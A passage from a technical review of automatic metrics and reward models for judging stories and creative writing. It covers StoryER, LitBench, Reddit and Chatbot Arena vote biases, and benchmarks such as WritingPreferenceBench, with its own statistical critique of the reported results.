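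Perplexity has the strangest row because its correlation changes sign. Chen and colleagues' description suggests that a positive figure means readers preferred less predictable text. If so, unpredictability counted slightly in favor of human stories, especially scary ones, and heavily against text in the coherence test. This would make sense if human writers are usually unpredictable on purpose and weak language models by accident, a difference that perplexity can't detect.

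It would be a mistake to conclude from the machine stories that readers don't care about coherence. Chen and colleagues had deliberately removed the incoherent ones, and a quality that hardly varies can't explain much. Suppose that coherence and enjoyment have a correlation of r across all stories, and that selection shrinks the spread of coherence to a fraction u of its original size. If the relationship is linear, the correlation among the remaining stories is

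r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

With r = 0.6 and u = 0.25, this gives 0.18, close to MANPLTS's 0.16. Coherence could therefore matter a great deal overall and still do little to predict which of two coherent stories people will enjoy more. As language models make fewer obvious mistakes, more comparisons are between two coherent stories.

Coherence decides some of readers' preferences between stories. Xia and colleagues sorted the 1,133 items in their story benchmark by the quality on which the preferred story had the largest lead. That quality was coherence in 265 items (23%), just behind creativity with 292. Language models supplied the scores, so these shares are only a rough guide to what mattered to readers.

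### One score for both qualities

The version of StoryER in the table's last row tries to measure coherence and preference together. For each popular and unpopular story, it also trains on a story damaged by the methods of UNION or MANPLTS. The loss has two parts:

L = max(0, s(unpopular) − s(popular) + 0.3) + max(0, s(damaged) − s(unpopular) + 0.3)

The loss is zero if the popular story scores 0.9, the unpopular one 0.5 and the damaged one 0.1. If the unpopular story scores 0.7 instead, it is too close to the popular one and the loss is 0.1. Since all scores lie between 0 and 1, the loss can reach zero only if unpopular human stories score between 0.3 and 0.7.

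The correlation with coherence rose from 0.19 to 0.75, but every measure of how well the metric predicts preference fell. Accuracy on the vote pairs dropped from 73.9% to 70.4%, or to 69.0% in another of Chen and colleagues' tables. The lower correlations are weaker evidence of this decline than the drop in accuracy, because each comes from only 200 stories.

The average scores suggest how this happened. On the forum set, the combined version gave popular stories 0.88, unpopular ones 0.66, and damaged ones about 0.02. The gap between unpopular and damaged stories is twice the required margin, but the gap between popular and unpopular stories is smaller than the margin. Damage is much easier to detect than dullness, and the model seems to use most of its scoring range to separate damaged stories from intact ones.

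Chen and colleagues see the combined version as a step towards a single metric for both coherence and preference. A developer could instead run StoryER and MANPLTS separately. This would keep StoryER's higher agreement with preference, give almost the same agreement on coherence (0.73) as the combined version, and show which kind of problem a low-scoring story had.

### Low scores for books and fairy tales

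Chen and colleagues then computed average scores for many kinds of text, including some from outside Reddit:

| Texts | UNION | MANPLTS | StoryER | StoryER with damaged stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum stories, unpopular | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.35 | 0.66 |
| Forum stories, popular | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Scary stories, unpopular | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.63 |
| Scary stories, popular | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.88 |
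| Machine stories, model trained on unpopular stories | 0.69 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Machine stories, model trained on popular stories | 0.59 | 0.00 | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| UNION's damaged stories | 0.36 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| MANPLTS's damaged stories | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.03 |
| Fairy tales | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| Children's books | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| BookCorpus, a collection of books | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.42 |

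UNION and MANPLTS scored popular stories at most 0.07 higher than unpopular ones, while StoryER scored them at least 0.34 higher. StoryER also did better on rank correlation, which is a fairer comparison because the size of the gaps partly depends on how widely each metric spreads its scores.

The combined version was also worse at distinguishing between machine-written stories. StoryER scored stories from the model trained on popular stories higher than those from the model trained on unpopular ones, but the combined version scored both at 0.29. The likely reason is that a language model wrote MANPLTS's damaged stories, so a metric trained to rank them last also learns to give machine writing low scores, whatever its quality.

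StoryER scored all three book collections below even the forum's unpopular stories. Fairy tales got about the same average score as UNION's damaged stories, and children's books matched the stories with damaged plots.

These averages don't show that forum readers would dislike the books. StoryER's main training compares only stories for the same prompt, so it doesn't establish how scores for different kinds of text should compare. Chen and colleagues warn that the metric gives unpredictable results for two unrelated stories and recommend using it only to compare stories written for the same prompt.

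Still, all three averages were low, which seems unlikely to be just an arbitrary difference in level. Chen and colleagues suspect that a different writing style changes what readers want from a story. Length may also matter, because a forum story is complete within 800 words while a passage from a long book has no ending of its own. But length can't be the whole explanation, since the fairy tales were short and scored lowest.

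For *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) built a newer set of vote pairs from the WritingPrompts forum and read 50 of the pairs closely. The winning stories often had an unexpected twist, a clever punchline or surprising humour. In one, a tyrannical queen wins over her opponents with absurd politeness. Many losing stories felt dry, and some were hard to finish because they were confusing or had too many characters. Some losing stories had grammatical errors or were incoherent, but this was not typical.

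Fifty pairs is a small sample, but the result is consistent with StoryER's. It also helps explain why fairy tales score poorly, since a metric that has learned to favor twists may give traditional tales low scores. The votes contain no information about the other reasons people read fairy tales.

StoryER's scores correlated with ratings as strongly on stories from a scary-story forum as on stories from WritingPrompts, the forum its training data came from. Horror was the top aspect for 36.5% of the scary stories and 0.5% of the WritingPrompts stories. However, both forums are on Reddit, and their stories are written in a similar style. A publisher of children's books would need preferences from children or their parents before trusting such a metric.

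### Later results on StoryER's data

Two later evaluators use StoryER's aspect ratings rather than its vote pairs. Their results are correlations with ratings of aspects such as the ending or the characters, so they can't be compared with the 73.9%.

In *COKE*, Joshi, Venkatapathy and colleagues (2025) first measured how closely annotators agreed about the same aspect of the same story. The intraclass correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.17 for humour and sadness to 0.37 for how heartwarming a story was. Chen and colleagues had reported a Spearman correlation of 0.91 between annotators, and it isn't clear why the figures differ so much.

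COKE uses a small language model trained to list keywords that might explain a reader's rating. A second model predicts the rating from the story and the keywords, and COKE averages its predictions over 100 different lists. Joshi and colleagues found a Pearson correlation of 0.31 between these averages and individual annotators' ratings. The correlation was 0.11 for GPT-4 and 0.30 between one annotator's ratings and another's.

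Joshi and colleagues call this human-level performance, but that standard is low. If annotators' ratings scatter randomly around a shared opinion, a metric that predicted that opinion perfectly would have a correlation of √0.30, or about 0.55, with a single annotator's ratings. COKE's correlation is a little over half that.

*EvolvR* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest figure. Language models wrote explanations for known human ratings of pairs of stories, in the voices of characters such as an academic and a sharp-tongued reader. Automatic checks removed about a third of the 800,000 explanations, including those whose reasoning would have supported the opposite verdict equally well. A 7-billion-parameter model then learned to compare two stories, explain its reasoning and rate both.

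EvolvR's Pearson correlation with the aspect ratings was 0.68. Among the prompted commercial models, OpenAI's o3 reached 0.57, Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.55 and GPT-4o 0.48. Wang and colleagues list COKE's 0.31 in the same table, but their test can't be equivalent to COKE's, because EvolvR and o3 both scored above the 0.55 ceiling that COKE's test implies.

In a more informative comparison from EvolvR's own experiments, the same base model reached only 0.57 when it learned to rate one story at a time, so learning from pairs seems to help even when the goal is a rating. The version that Wang and colleagues published in July 2026 still reports the best results on StoryER's data. But the commercial models in the 2025 comparison are now out of date, and current ones may well do better.

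Enjoyment remains harder to predict than other qualities. *What Makes a Good Story and How Can We Measure It?* (2024), a survey of story evaluation, found that methods based on large language models were the best substitute for human judges but still had trouble assessing how interesting a story was.

EvolvR also performs poorly on unfamiliar data. On OpenMEVA, where each story has a single overall rating, its correlation with those ratings was only 0.21. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the lack of separate ratings for each aspect. The other open evaluators they tested did slightly worse, but UNION had roughly matched EvolvR's result on OpenMEVA in 2021, when it was trained on one story collection and tested on the other.

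## Can community votes stand in for readers' preferences?

Websites such as Reddit supply millions of votes on texts for free, and StoryER's results suggest that a metric can learn something about enjoyment from them. But people cast these votes while browsing, not while comparing two texts for a researcher. If N people see a text, a share u of them vote it up and a share d vote it down, its final score is

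score = N × (u − d)

Only the shares of viewers who vote a text up or down can reflect whether readers liked it. The number of viewers depends on how long the text has been on display, how high the site ranks it and how many people follow its topic. A story that 6% of 500 viewers vote up gets 30 upvotes, fewer than the 40 for a story that 4% of 1,000 viewers vote up.

The shares don't measure liking alone either, because voters can see the author's name and the votes so far. Fein and colleagues, who built the LitBench vote pairs, say that humour, social dynamics, time of posting and the author's reputation can affect a story's votes. Some of these carry information about quality. Wang, Chen and Li (2017) point out in *Predicting the Quality of Short Narratives from Social Media* that an author may have a large following because of consistently good writing.

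The voters are also a small and unusual group. *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (Glenski and Weninger, 2016) cites a rule of thumb that about 90% of a site's users only look, 9% edit or vote, and 1% contribute new material. Fein and colleagues cite reports that Reddit users are disproportionately male, educated and middle-aged.

The harm these influences do depends on whether they are related to features of the text. A classifier that sees only the text can't learn which stories got their votes by luck, so luck acts like random labelling errors and lowers the highest accuracy any metric can reach. But if long stories or stories on popular themes get more votes for reasons unrelated to liking, the classifier can learn to favour length or theme.

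### What one early vote does

Good texts attract votes throughout their time on display, so early and late votes would correlate even if nobody looked at the count. In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) ran a randomised experiment to test whether the count itself affects later votes. Over five months, they randomly assigned 101,281 comments on a news site similar to Reddit to start with an extra upvote, an extra downvote or neither, so differences in quality couldn't explain differences in the results.

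The next person to see an upvoted comment was 32% more likely to upvote it than the next person to see an untouched one. For example, if 5% of viewers would normally have upvoted the comment, the extra vote would raise that to 6.6%. This advantage accumulated, and upvoted comments finished with scores 25% higher on average. Downvotes also led to more downvotes, but other users corrected them with upvotes, and the two effects cancelled out.

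An extra vote could have this effect by changing people's opinions or by drawing in a different kind of voter. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, explains that the researchers could examine both possibilities because they observed the same users many times. They found little evidence that the extra vote attracted a different kind of voter, and concluded that changed opinions were at least part of the cause. The effect also varied across the subjects studied, which did not include fiction. MIT News reports that it appeared for politics, business, and culture and society, but not for economics, IT, general news or "fun".

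Glenski and Weninger ran a similar experiment on Reddit, with 93,019 posts and about 96,000 comments, and found a different pattern. One random upvote raised the final score of a post by 11% on average but had no significant effect on the average score of comments. One random downvote lowered the score of posts by 5% and of comments by 37%.

Visibility probably explains this. Reddit ranks posts by votes, so an upvote brings a post more viewers. Reddit also shows only the top 200 comments by default, so in a long discussion a single downvote may hide a comment. The earlier site ordered comments by date, so a downvote couldn't hide them.

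The result for comments matters most here, because stories on the WritingPrompts forum are comments on a prompt. But it probably overstates the danger, because Glenski and Weninger chose comments on fast-rising posts, where competition for visibility is fierce, whereas few writing prompts attract hundreds of stories.

### From vote counts to matched pairs

Wang and colleagues tried to predict vote counts directly. They collected 54,484 answers to questions such as "what does it feel like to be poor" from the question-and-answer website Quora, and used a classifier to pick out 28,320 that told a story. The mean number of upvotes per story was 454 but the median was 11, so they predicted the logarithm of the count, which keeps a few very popular stories from dominating.

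Wang and colleagues did not pair the stories. To allow for exposure, they gave the model the number of views as an input, along with the question, the story and features such as the number of grammatical mistakes. This only partly solves the problem. Quora shows highly rated answers first, so a good story gets more views, and adjusting for views also removes some of the effect of quality.

The best neural network tested had a mean squared error of 0.444, 18% lower than the 0.542 of a random forest, an older method that combines many decision trees. An error of 0.444 on this logarithmic scale means a typical prediction was wrong by a factor of about two.

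The question improved the network's predictions more than the story did. With only view counts and other simple features, the error was 0.576. Adding the story's text lowered it to 0.542, and then adding the question lowered it to 0.444, a reduction almost three times as large. The question may help the network interpret the story, but it also identifies the topic, and knowing that a topic is popular doesn't help anyone choose between two stories about it.

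Comparing texts written for the same prompt removes this advantage. *Dialogue Response Ranking Training with Large-Scale Human Feedback Data* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) uses such comparisons to train DialogRPT, a set of models that rank replies in a conversation. Each pair comes from Reddit discussions of 2011 and 2012 and consists of two replies to the same comment, posted no more than an hour apart. The winner's lead must exceed a minimum, and the winner can't have more downvotes than upvotes.

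DialogRPT was trained on 133 million pairs, but only 40.7 million of them compare votes. Another 47 million compare how many direct replies a comment received or how long the conversation continued after it. The remaining 46 million or so pair a human reply with a random or machine-written one. Votes and replies were only weakly correlated, with a rank correlation of about 0.35, probably because someone who agrees with a comment can vote for it without writing anything.

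On new pairs from 2013, the model trained on votes picked the winning reply 68.3% of the time. Choosing the longer reply was right 53.1% of the time, and a simple score based on individual words was right 57.1% of the time. For the comment "I love NLP!", the model gave the reply "Me too!" a score of 0.17 and a reply offering a free textbook a score of 0.61.

Gao and colleagues then tested the models against the choices of five judges who weren't voting on Reddit. The judges compared 1,000 pairs of machine-written replies and chose the one in each pair they would rather send or receive. A weighted combination of the three models trained on votes and replies matched their choices 62.9% of the time. Multiplying its output by a classifier's estimate of how human-like the reply was raised this to 79.2%.

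This suggests that votes on human replies contain little information about the mistakes machines make, since people rarely make them. But Gao and colleagues give no result for the human-like classifier alone, so it isn't clear how much the votes contributed to the 79.2%.

The one-hour limit still leaves the earlier reply with a head start. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which Ethayarajh and colleagues released in 2023, has about 385,000 pairs of Reddit comments from 18 forums on subjects from cooking to legal advice. It includes only pairs in which the later comment has the higher score. If the later comment had no more viewers than the earlier one, a larger share of its viewers must have liked it enough to vote for it.

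In the opening example, suppose the story with 500 viewers is the later one. If 10% of them vote for it, it beats the earlier story 50 votes to 40, and the pair qualifies. If only 6% do, it loses 40 to 30, and the rule discards a pair that would have had a misleading label. SteamSHP-XL, a model trained on this dataset and on ratings of chatbot replies, picked the preferred response about 73% of the time.

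The rule's weakness is its assumption that a later comment hasn't had more viewers than an earlier one. A few lucky votes can move a later comment above an earlier one in the ranking, and it can then get the larger audience. The rule accounts for the extra time earlier comments have to collect votes, but not for herding, where people's votes are influenced by the votes already cast.

### How LitBench selects its pairs

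LitBench applies the Stanford rule to fiction. Fein and colleagues took stories from WritingPrompts, the same forum as StoryER, and filtered them in four steps:

1. They kept stories with at least 10 upvotes, at least 50 words and no more than 2,048 tokens.
2. They paired stories for the same prompt and dropped pairs in which the gap in upvotes was less than 25% of the winner's count.
3. They kept a pair only if the winner appeared later than the loser.
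4. They removed pairs until the winner was the longer story as often as it was the shorter one.

This left 43,827 training pairs from before 2023 and 2,480 test pairs from later. Splitting them by date prevents overlap and makes it less likely that the language models had already seen the test stories.

LitBench's minimum of 10 upvotes excludes stories that hardly anyone noticed. The losing stories in StoryER had scores of zero or below, so many of them may have had no readers. Because LitBench's losing stories had some success, its comparisons are harder but more relevant to choosing between competent stories.

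The 25% gap is fairly lenient for stories with few upvotes. A story with 14 upvotes qualifies as the winner over one with 10, because the difference of 4 is 29% of 14. If 24 upvotes fell at random on two equally good stories, they would split at least this unevenly 54% of the time. Many losing stories have close to 10 upvotes, but the winners' counts vary widely, so it's hard to say what share of the pairs are this close.

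The randomised experiments also help to judge the gap. Suppose that two stories would each have finished with 20 votes. If an early upvote raised one of them by 25%, the average effect that Muchnik and colleagues found, the score would be 25 to 20. The gap would be 20% of the winner's count, and the filter would remove the pair. But if an early downvote lowered one story by 37%, as on Reddit comments, the score would be 20 to 12.6. The gap would be 37%, and the filter would keep the pair even though a single vote had decided its label. Since either story could receive the early downvote, such pairs add noise rather than a systematic bias.

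Length is different because a classifier can detect it. Before the fourth step, the longer story won in 65% of pairs, so a metric that only counted words would have been right that often. Fein and colleagues sorted the pairs into 100 groups by the difference in length and removed pairs until the distribution was symmetrical, so that counting words does no better than guessing.

Balancing for length may remove some genuine preference. A longer story has more room for characters and a proper ending, and readers may like it better for that reason. Balancing is probably still right for a metric that will judge language models, because a model can add words much more easily than it can write a good ending.

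### What the filters change

To test the filters, Fein and colleagues trained the same small Bradley–Terry reward model, based on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, on less carefully filtered pairs. They tested every version on the final LitBench test set.

| Training pairs | Number | Time rule | Lengths balanced | Accuracy levels off near |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 10 upvotes and a minimum gap | 395,000 | No | No | 65% |
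| Later winner and a minimum gap | 1.03 million | Yes | No | 70% |
| Full LitBench filtering | 43,827 | Yes | Yes | Above 70% |

The smallest set gave the best results, even though one of the others had more than 20 times as many pairs. This is good evidence that adding more votes doesn't make up for confounding. The reward model trained on the 1.03 million pairs scored the longer story higher in most cases, so it had learned to use length as a shortcut, which the fourth step is meant to remove.

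The table doesn't isolate the effect of each filter, though. The first set lacks both the time rule and length balancing. The second adds the time rule, but it also differs in size and apparently has no minimum of 10 upvotes, so the 5-point difference between them can't all be credited to the time rule.

The test set also follows the same rules as the full training set, which gives that training set an advantage. A metric that favours long stories gains nothing from doing so on a test with balanced lengths, but it would have scored higher on the original pairs. The experiment shows that filtering helps a metric predict filtered votes, but testing whether it also helps predict what readers like would require readers' own judgments.

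### Trained models and prompted judges

With larger base models, the best reward models reached 78% on the test pairs:

| Evaluator | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Discriminative reward model (Llama, 8 billion parameters) | 78% |
| Generative reward model, verdict only | 78% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, prompted | 73% |
| Generative reward model, reasoning before the verdict | 72% |
| DeepSeek-R1, prompted | 71% |
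| GPT-4.1, prompted | 70% |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters, prompted | 58% |

The margin of error on 2,480 pairs is a little under two points either way, so the 5-point lead over Claude is probably real. Between two Llama models of the same size, training on votes raised accuracy from 58% to 78%, which suggests that Llama's main limitation was a lack of training on what this forum's readers vote for, rather than its ability to read the stories.

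To help the judges, Fein and colleagues wrote several prompts, including some in which the judge had to predict which story would get more upvotes on Reddit. For each family of models, they used the prompt that was most accurate on 500 training pairs. But a prompt can only describe the forum's taste, and the reward models were trained on more than 40,000 examples of it.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet is several generations old, so its 73% is weak evidence of how well a current judge would do. Current models may also have been trained on the test stories or discussions of them, so a new comparison would need newer stories.

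The generative reward model was about 6 points less accurate when it reasoned before giving its verdict. It had learned to reason from explanations written by GPT-4.1, which was itself right only 70% of the time. Fein and colleagues suggest that explicit reasoning adds noise to judgements of stories. Another possibility is that the model learned a weaker judge's mistakes by imitating its explanations. The prompted judges were 14.8 points more accurate when their explanations discussed the plot, but most other features of the explanations made little difference.

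### The best and worst of 64 stories

Choosing between new machine-written stories is a different task from predicting votes on human ones. Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 LitBench prompts. Their 8-billion-parameter reward model ranked the stories, and 46 crowdworkers from the United States and Britain compared the highest-ranked story for each prompt with the lowest-ranked. Between 10 and 13 people judged each pair.

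In the 2025 preprint, Fein and colleagues report that the annotators chose the story the reward model preferred 57% of the time and the other story 41% of the time. The version published in March 2026 gives 56.4% and 43.6%. The preprint also reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet performed at chance in the same study. Fein and colleagues conclude that training on Reddit votes generalises to new machine-written stories.

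The result is in the right direction, but the evidence is weak. If the roughly 460 judgements were all independent, the 95% interval around 56.4% would run from 52% to 61%. But they cover only 40 pairs, and some pairs surely had a clearer winner than others. If the share of readers preferring the text the reward model scored higher varied between pairs with a standard deviation of 20 points, the interval would be about 49% to 64%, which just includes an even split.

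The size of the effect is a bigger concern, because the best and worst of 64 should be the easiest pair to tell apart. Suppose that the reward model's scores and a single reader's opinions of the stories both follow normal distributions, with a correlation of ρ. The highest and lowest of 64 scores are then about 4.7 standard deviations apart on average, and the reader prefers the higher-scoring story with probability

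P = Φ(4.7ρ / √(2(1 − ρ²)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A P of 56.4% implies a ρ of only about 0.05. For two stories picked at random from the 64, the reward model would agree with the reader about 51.5% of the time. In best-of-n selection, the story with the highest score would beat a random one from the same batch about 53% of the time. Even if the true figure for best against worst were 64%, agreement on random pairs would be only about 53%.

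Readers' different tastes can't easily explain this. If two readers' opinions of the same stories correlated at only 0.1, a perfect metric would still correlate at √0.1, or 0.32, with each reader, by the same reasoning as for COKE. According to the formula, a reader would then prefer the metric's top-ranked story to its bottom-ranked one 86% of the time. Either the crowdworkers' choices were almost random, perhaps because the 64 stories were very similar, or the reward model captured little of what they liked.

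The 56% and the 78% are not directly comparable, because the first measures agreement with individual people and the second with the combined votes of many. The reward model had also trained only on human-written stories. Still, the 56% is more relevant to a developer who wants to use this metric to pick the best of several machine-written stories. The crowdworkers didn't judge the LitBench pairs, so the study doesn't show how often an ordinary reader agrees with the forum's votes.

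### Writing styles that voters reward

Fein and colleagues also looked for the qualities that distinguish winning stories. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences between winners and losers. This kind of network breaks a text's numerical representation into a small number of features that people can interpret. A linear model using 32 of these features picked the winner in 61.2% of new pairs. A language model described each feature, and the linear model's weights show which features were associated with winning.

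| Feature | Weight |
|---|---|
| Detailed inner thoughts and emotional reflection | +0.18 |
| Stories about storytelling, or that address the reader | +0.16 |
| Dialogue with wit, irony or dark humour | +0.14 |
| Warm family relationships | +0.11 |
| Vivid pain, illness or death | −0.05 |
| Abrupt change from despair to hope | −0.07 |
| Long explanations of the invented world | −0.08 |
| First-person narration focused on the narrator | −0.29 |

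Fein and colleagues take this as a sign that the votes contain information about writing quality and not just popularity. Some of the features support this view, since writing teachers also warn against long explanations of an invented world. Others look more like the forum's taste. The feature with the largest weight in the table is a preference for first-person or third-person narration, which is hardly a measure of quality.

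The weights also need careful interpretation because the features overlap. A first-person story is likely to include the narrator's inner thoughts, so the same story can gain from being in first person and lose from including those thoughts. The accuracy of 61.2% is well below the reward models' 78%, so much of what predicts votes isn't in the table.

*The Wisdom of the Loudest* (Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan, 2026), a much larger study, found related patterns in another part of Reddit. The researchers studied an AI search tool that answers questions with material from Reddit discussions. They submitted 10,000 questions based on posts in 20 advice and support forums, and collected about 338,000 discussions containing 14.7 million comments. They also checked which styles went with higher scores among comments in the same discussion.

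Comments in formal language tended to get more votes, while those expressing positive emotion or personal experience tended to get fewer. The measure of personal experience combines words such as "I" with the past tense and words for feelings and perceptions. Comments with negative emotion or toxic language tended to score higher, but only very slightly, with coefficients of 0.016 and 0.011 on a scale from 0 for the lowest-scoring comment in a discussion to 1 for the highest.

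These are correlations, and comparing comments within a discussion doesn't remove the effects of timing or early votes. Personal stories may get fewer votes partly because people post them later or deeper in a conversation. But a classifier trained on the votes would learn the pattern whatever its cause. It would give a lower score to a supportive reply from someone who had been through the same illness, even though that may be what the person asking most wanted to read.

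The same preference could be harmless in a metric for technical answers, so the style that a forum rewards has to suit the metric's purpose. Fiction voters seem to respond to emotion differently from advice voters. In the LitBench features, emotional reflection and family warmth count in a story's favor, whereas positive emotion counts against a comment in the advice discussions. Both sets of results give some form of first-person writing a negative weight, but a narrator in a story and a person describing a real illness are too different for this to count as the same finding.

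### Votes between anonymous chatbots

Chatbot Arena, a website launched in 2023 by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, avoids most of the problems with Reddit votes. A user types a prompt, sees replies from two unnamed language models side by side, and votes for one or for a tie. The site reveals the names only after the vote. Both replies have the same audience and the same time on display, and the voter can't see earlier votes. A version of the Bradley–Terry model then turns the votes into a ranking.

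The votes agree fairly well with careful judgement. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports that experts agreed with users' votes on the site in 72% to 83% of the comparisons they checked. Two experts agreed with each other in 79% to 90%.

Community voting doesn't control who votes or what they ask. Users can also prefer a confident, well-formatted reply without checking whether it's correct. This is less of a problem for creative writing than for factual questions, but quick votes still favour text that makes a good first impression.

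The main criticism in 2025 concerned the leaderboard. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues found that a few large companies could test many private versions of a model on the site and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 open-weight models together received about 30%. Training on such data raised a model's win rate on a related automatic benchmark from 23.5% to 49.9%.

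The organisers disputed several of the figures and the conclusion that the rankings were unfair. They said any developer could test models before release, and that this helped companies find the version people liked best. They also objected that the benchmark in the training experiment used a language model as the judge, so its results didn't show how much a model would gain in human votes.

Both sides are partly right about private testing. If 27 versions are equally good, the highest measured score will exceed the true one by about two standard errors. With a standard error of 10 points on the leaderboard's scale, the false gain is 20 points, equivalent to winning 53% of comparisons instead of 50%. Votes collected after release would remove this gain if the published score is based on them. But if one version really is better liked, choosing it is not an error, and its higher score is correct.

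This dispute is about rankings of whole systems. It casts less doubt on individual votes as training data for a metric, because a vote between two replies records the same preference no matter how many versions a company has tested. The uneven sampling matters more, because it means the training data contains many more replies from some companies' models than from others.

Votes from Reddit and from the arena don't seem to be interchangeable. Fein and colleagues tested their best LitBench reward model on 1,959 pairs from LM Arena, as the site was later called, and it picked the preferred text 53.75% of the time. With that many pairs, the result is reliably but only slightly above chance. The two groups of voters may want different things, or the reward model may be unable to judge machine writing because it was trained only on human stories. The weak result with crowdworkers makes the second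 explanation plausible. Training a reward model on arena votes and testing it on LitBench would help distinguish the two explanations.

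## How well do current reward models predict preferences about writing?

Like UNION and RUBER, a reward model learns to tell good text from bad, but it trains on preference pairs instead of damaged stories or random replies. Most reward models learn from preferences about general chatbot answers, where correctness and safety matter a lot, so it isn't obvious how much of what they learn applies to poems or short stories.

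Reward models have two main designs. Developers build a discriminative reward model by replacing the last layer of a language model, which normally predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number. They usually train it with the Bradley–Terry loss, so it closely resembles the BERT classifiers of 2020. A generative reward model remains an ordinary language model. It typically reads two responses, writes a critique of both and names the better one.

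The generative design takes more compute to run. To pick the best of 16 stories, a discriminative reward model computes 16 scores. A generative one that compares two stories at a time needs 15 comparisons for a knockout tournament, or 120 to compare every pair. The generative design is also harder to train well. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *EnGRICH* that the usual method, reinforcement learning, rewards the model whenever its verdict matches the label. With only two possible verdicts, a model will often be right after a poor critique, and training then reinforces the critique along with the verdict.

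### Pairs without obvious errors

In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2026) asked whether reward models can judge writing once the obvious errors are gone. They released their benchmark, WritingPreferenceBench, in October 2025 and revised the paper in January 2026. Twenty language models wrote five responses to each prompt, in 51 categories from poems and fantasy to product manuals. An automatic screen removed about 15% of the responses for bad grammar, factual inconsistencies or ignoring the prompt.

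Eleven trained annotators, four for English and seven for Chinese, then scored responses from 0 to 3, where 3 meant original and good enough to publish. A pair qualified if at least two of three annotators agreed on the better text and the scores differed by at least one point. The score requirement probably excluded more pairs than the agreement requirement, since two of any three people who each take a side must agree. The final set has 1,200 English pairs and 600 Chinese pairs, and guessing would score 50%.

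| Evaluator | Type | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | Generative reward model | 81.8% | 73.3% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | Generative reward model | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | Generative reward model | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Discriminative reward model | 62.6% | 55.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | Discriminative reward model | 53.1% | 52.0% |
| AceMath-7B | Discriminative reward model | 46.8% | 53.5% |
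| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | Discriminative reward model | 46.8% | 51.2% |
| Doubao-1.5-Pro | LLM judge | 68.7% | 62.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | LLM judge | 65.7% | 62.7% |
| Claude Opus 4, thinking | LLM judge | 61.0% | 56.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | LLM judge | 49.3% | 52.0% |
| OpenAI o3 | LLM judge | 48.1% | 42.0% |

Ying and colleagues report an average accuracy of 52.7% for the discriminative reward models and 53.9% for the 14 LLM judges they tested, all from 2025 or earlier. They report 81.8% for generative reward models that reason before giving a verdict, and suggest that judging subjective quality may require written reasoning.

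The 81.8% is the score of one model, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, on the English pairs. The six generative results in the table average 64.6%. Without that model, the generative average is about 58%, slightly below the 59% that the discriminative RM-Mistral-7B averages over the two languages. Reasoning alone doesn't explain RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B's high score, because RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B belongs to the same series, is the same size and also reasons first, yet scores 25 points lower in English.

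The discriminative models are also unrepresentative. AceMath-7B is a reward model for solutions to mathematics problems, so its failure on poems and advertisements is weak evidence about the discriminative design. Its results seem to contain a mistake. AceMath-7B and Skywork-Gemma-2-27B differ in maker and size, but they have the same English average and the same score in seven of the eight genres, to the first decimal place. At least one of these rows is presumably a copy. Leaving one out would raise the discriminative average only from 52.7% to 53.5%, so the general finding would still hold.

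The averages also hide some clear differences between models. Each model's score has a margin of error of about three points on the English pairs and four on the Chinese, so RM-Mistral-7B's 62.6% is well above chance and o3's 42.0% is well below it. An evaluator that reliably does worse than chance has consistent preferences that differ from the annotators'.

Ying and colleagues stress that the models are unstable, with accuracies ranging from 18.2% to 81.8% across genres. Both extremes occur in Chinese poetry, where nearly every model's score is a multiple of one eleventh. This implies that the genre has only about 11 pairs, and that the extremes are 2 and 9 correct answers. Random guessing would produce a result at least that extreme about 6.5% of the time, so a few such results are likely among 21 evaluators and several small genres. The paper reports a minimum of 20 pairs per category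 in each language, but that can't be right for Chinese, because 51 categories would require at least 1,020 pairs and there are only 600.

Some of the variation between genres may still be real. On English scripts, 13 of the 14 LLM judges scored below 50%. The percentages imply only 23 pairs, but the judges seem to have chosen the same scripts as one another rather than the ones the annotators preferred.

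The screening was also less complete than the description suggests. The preferred English texts average 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840, although the medians (962 and 792) are closer. A metric that always picked the longer text might beat several of the models in the table and would have been a useful comparison. Some of the remaining differences are plain faults rather than matters of taste. In the scoring guide, a score of 1 covers texts that follow a rigid template, use awkward words or are in the wrong language, and the median score of the rejected Chinese texts is 1. An evaluator could get some of these pairs right by detecting such faults, which makes accuracies near 50% look worse.

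### The best of four stories

StoryRMB, the benchmark that Xia and colleagues built for StoryAlign, has 1,133 items, each with a prompt and four stories. The stories average about 3,000 words. The evaluator has to pick the best of the four, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

The scores can't be read as pairwise accuracies. Suppose an evaluator picks the best of four stories in 75% of items. It ranks the best story above all three others in those items, and gets one, two or all three of these comparisons wrong in the rest. Its pairwise accuracy on the same stories is therefore between 75% and 92%.

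| Evaluator | Type | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| StoryReward-Qwen (8 billion parameters) | Discriminative, trained on stories | 75.0% |
| GPT-4o | LLM judge | 66.3% |
| Grok 3 | LLM judge | 62.4% |
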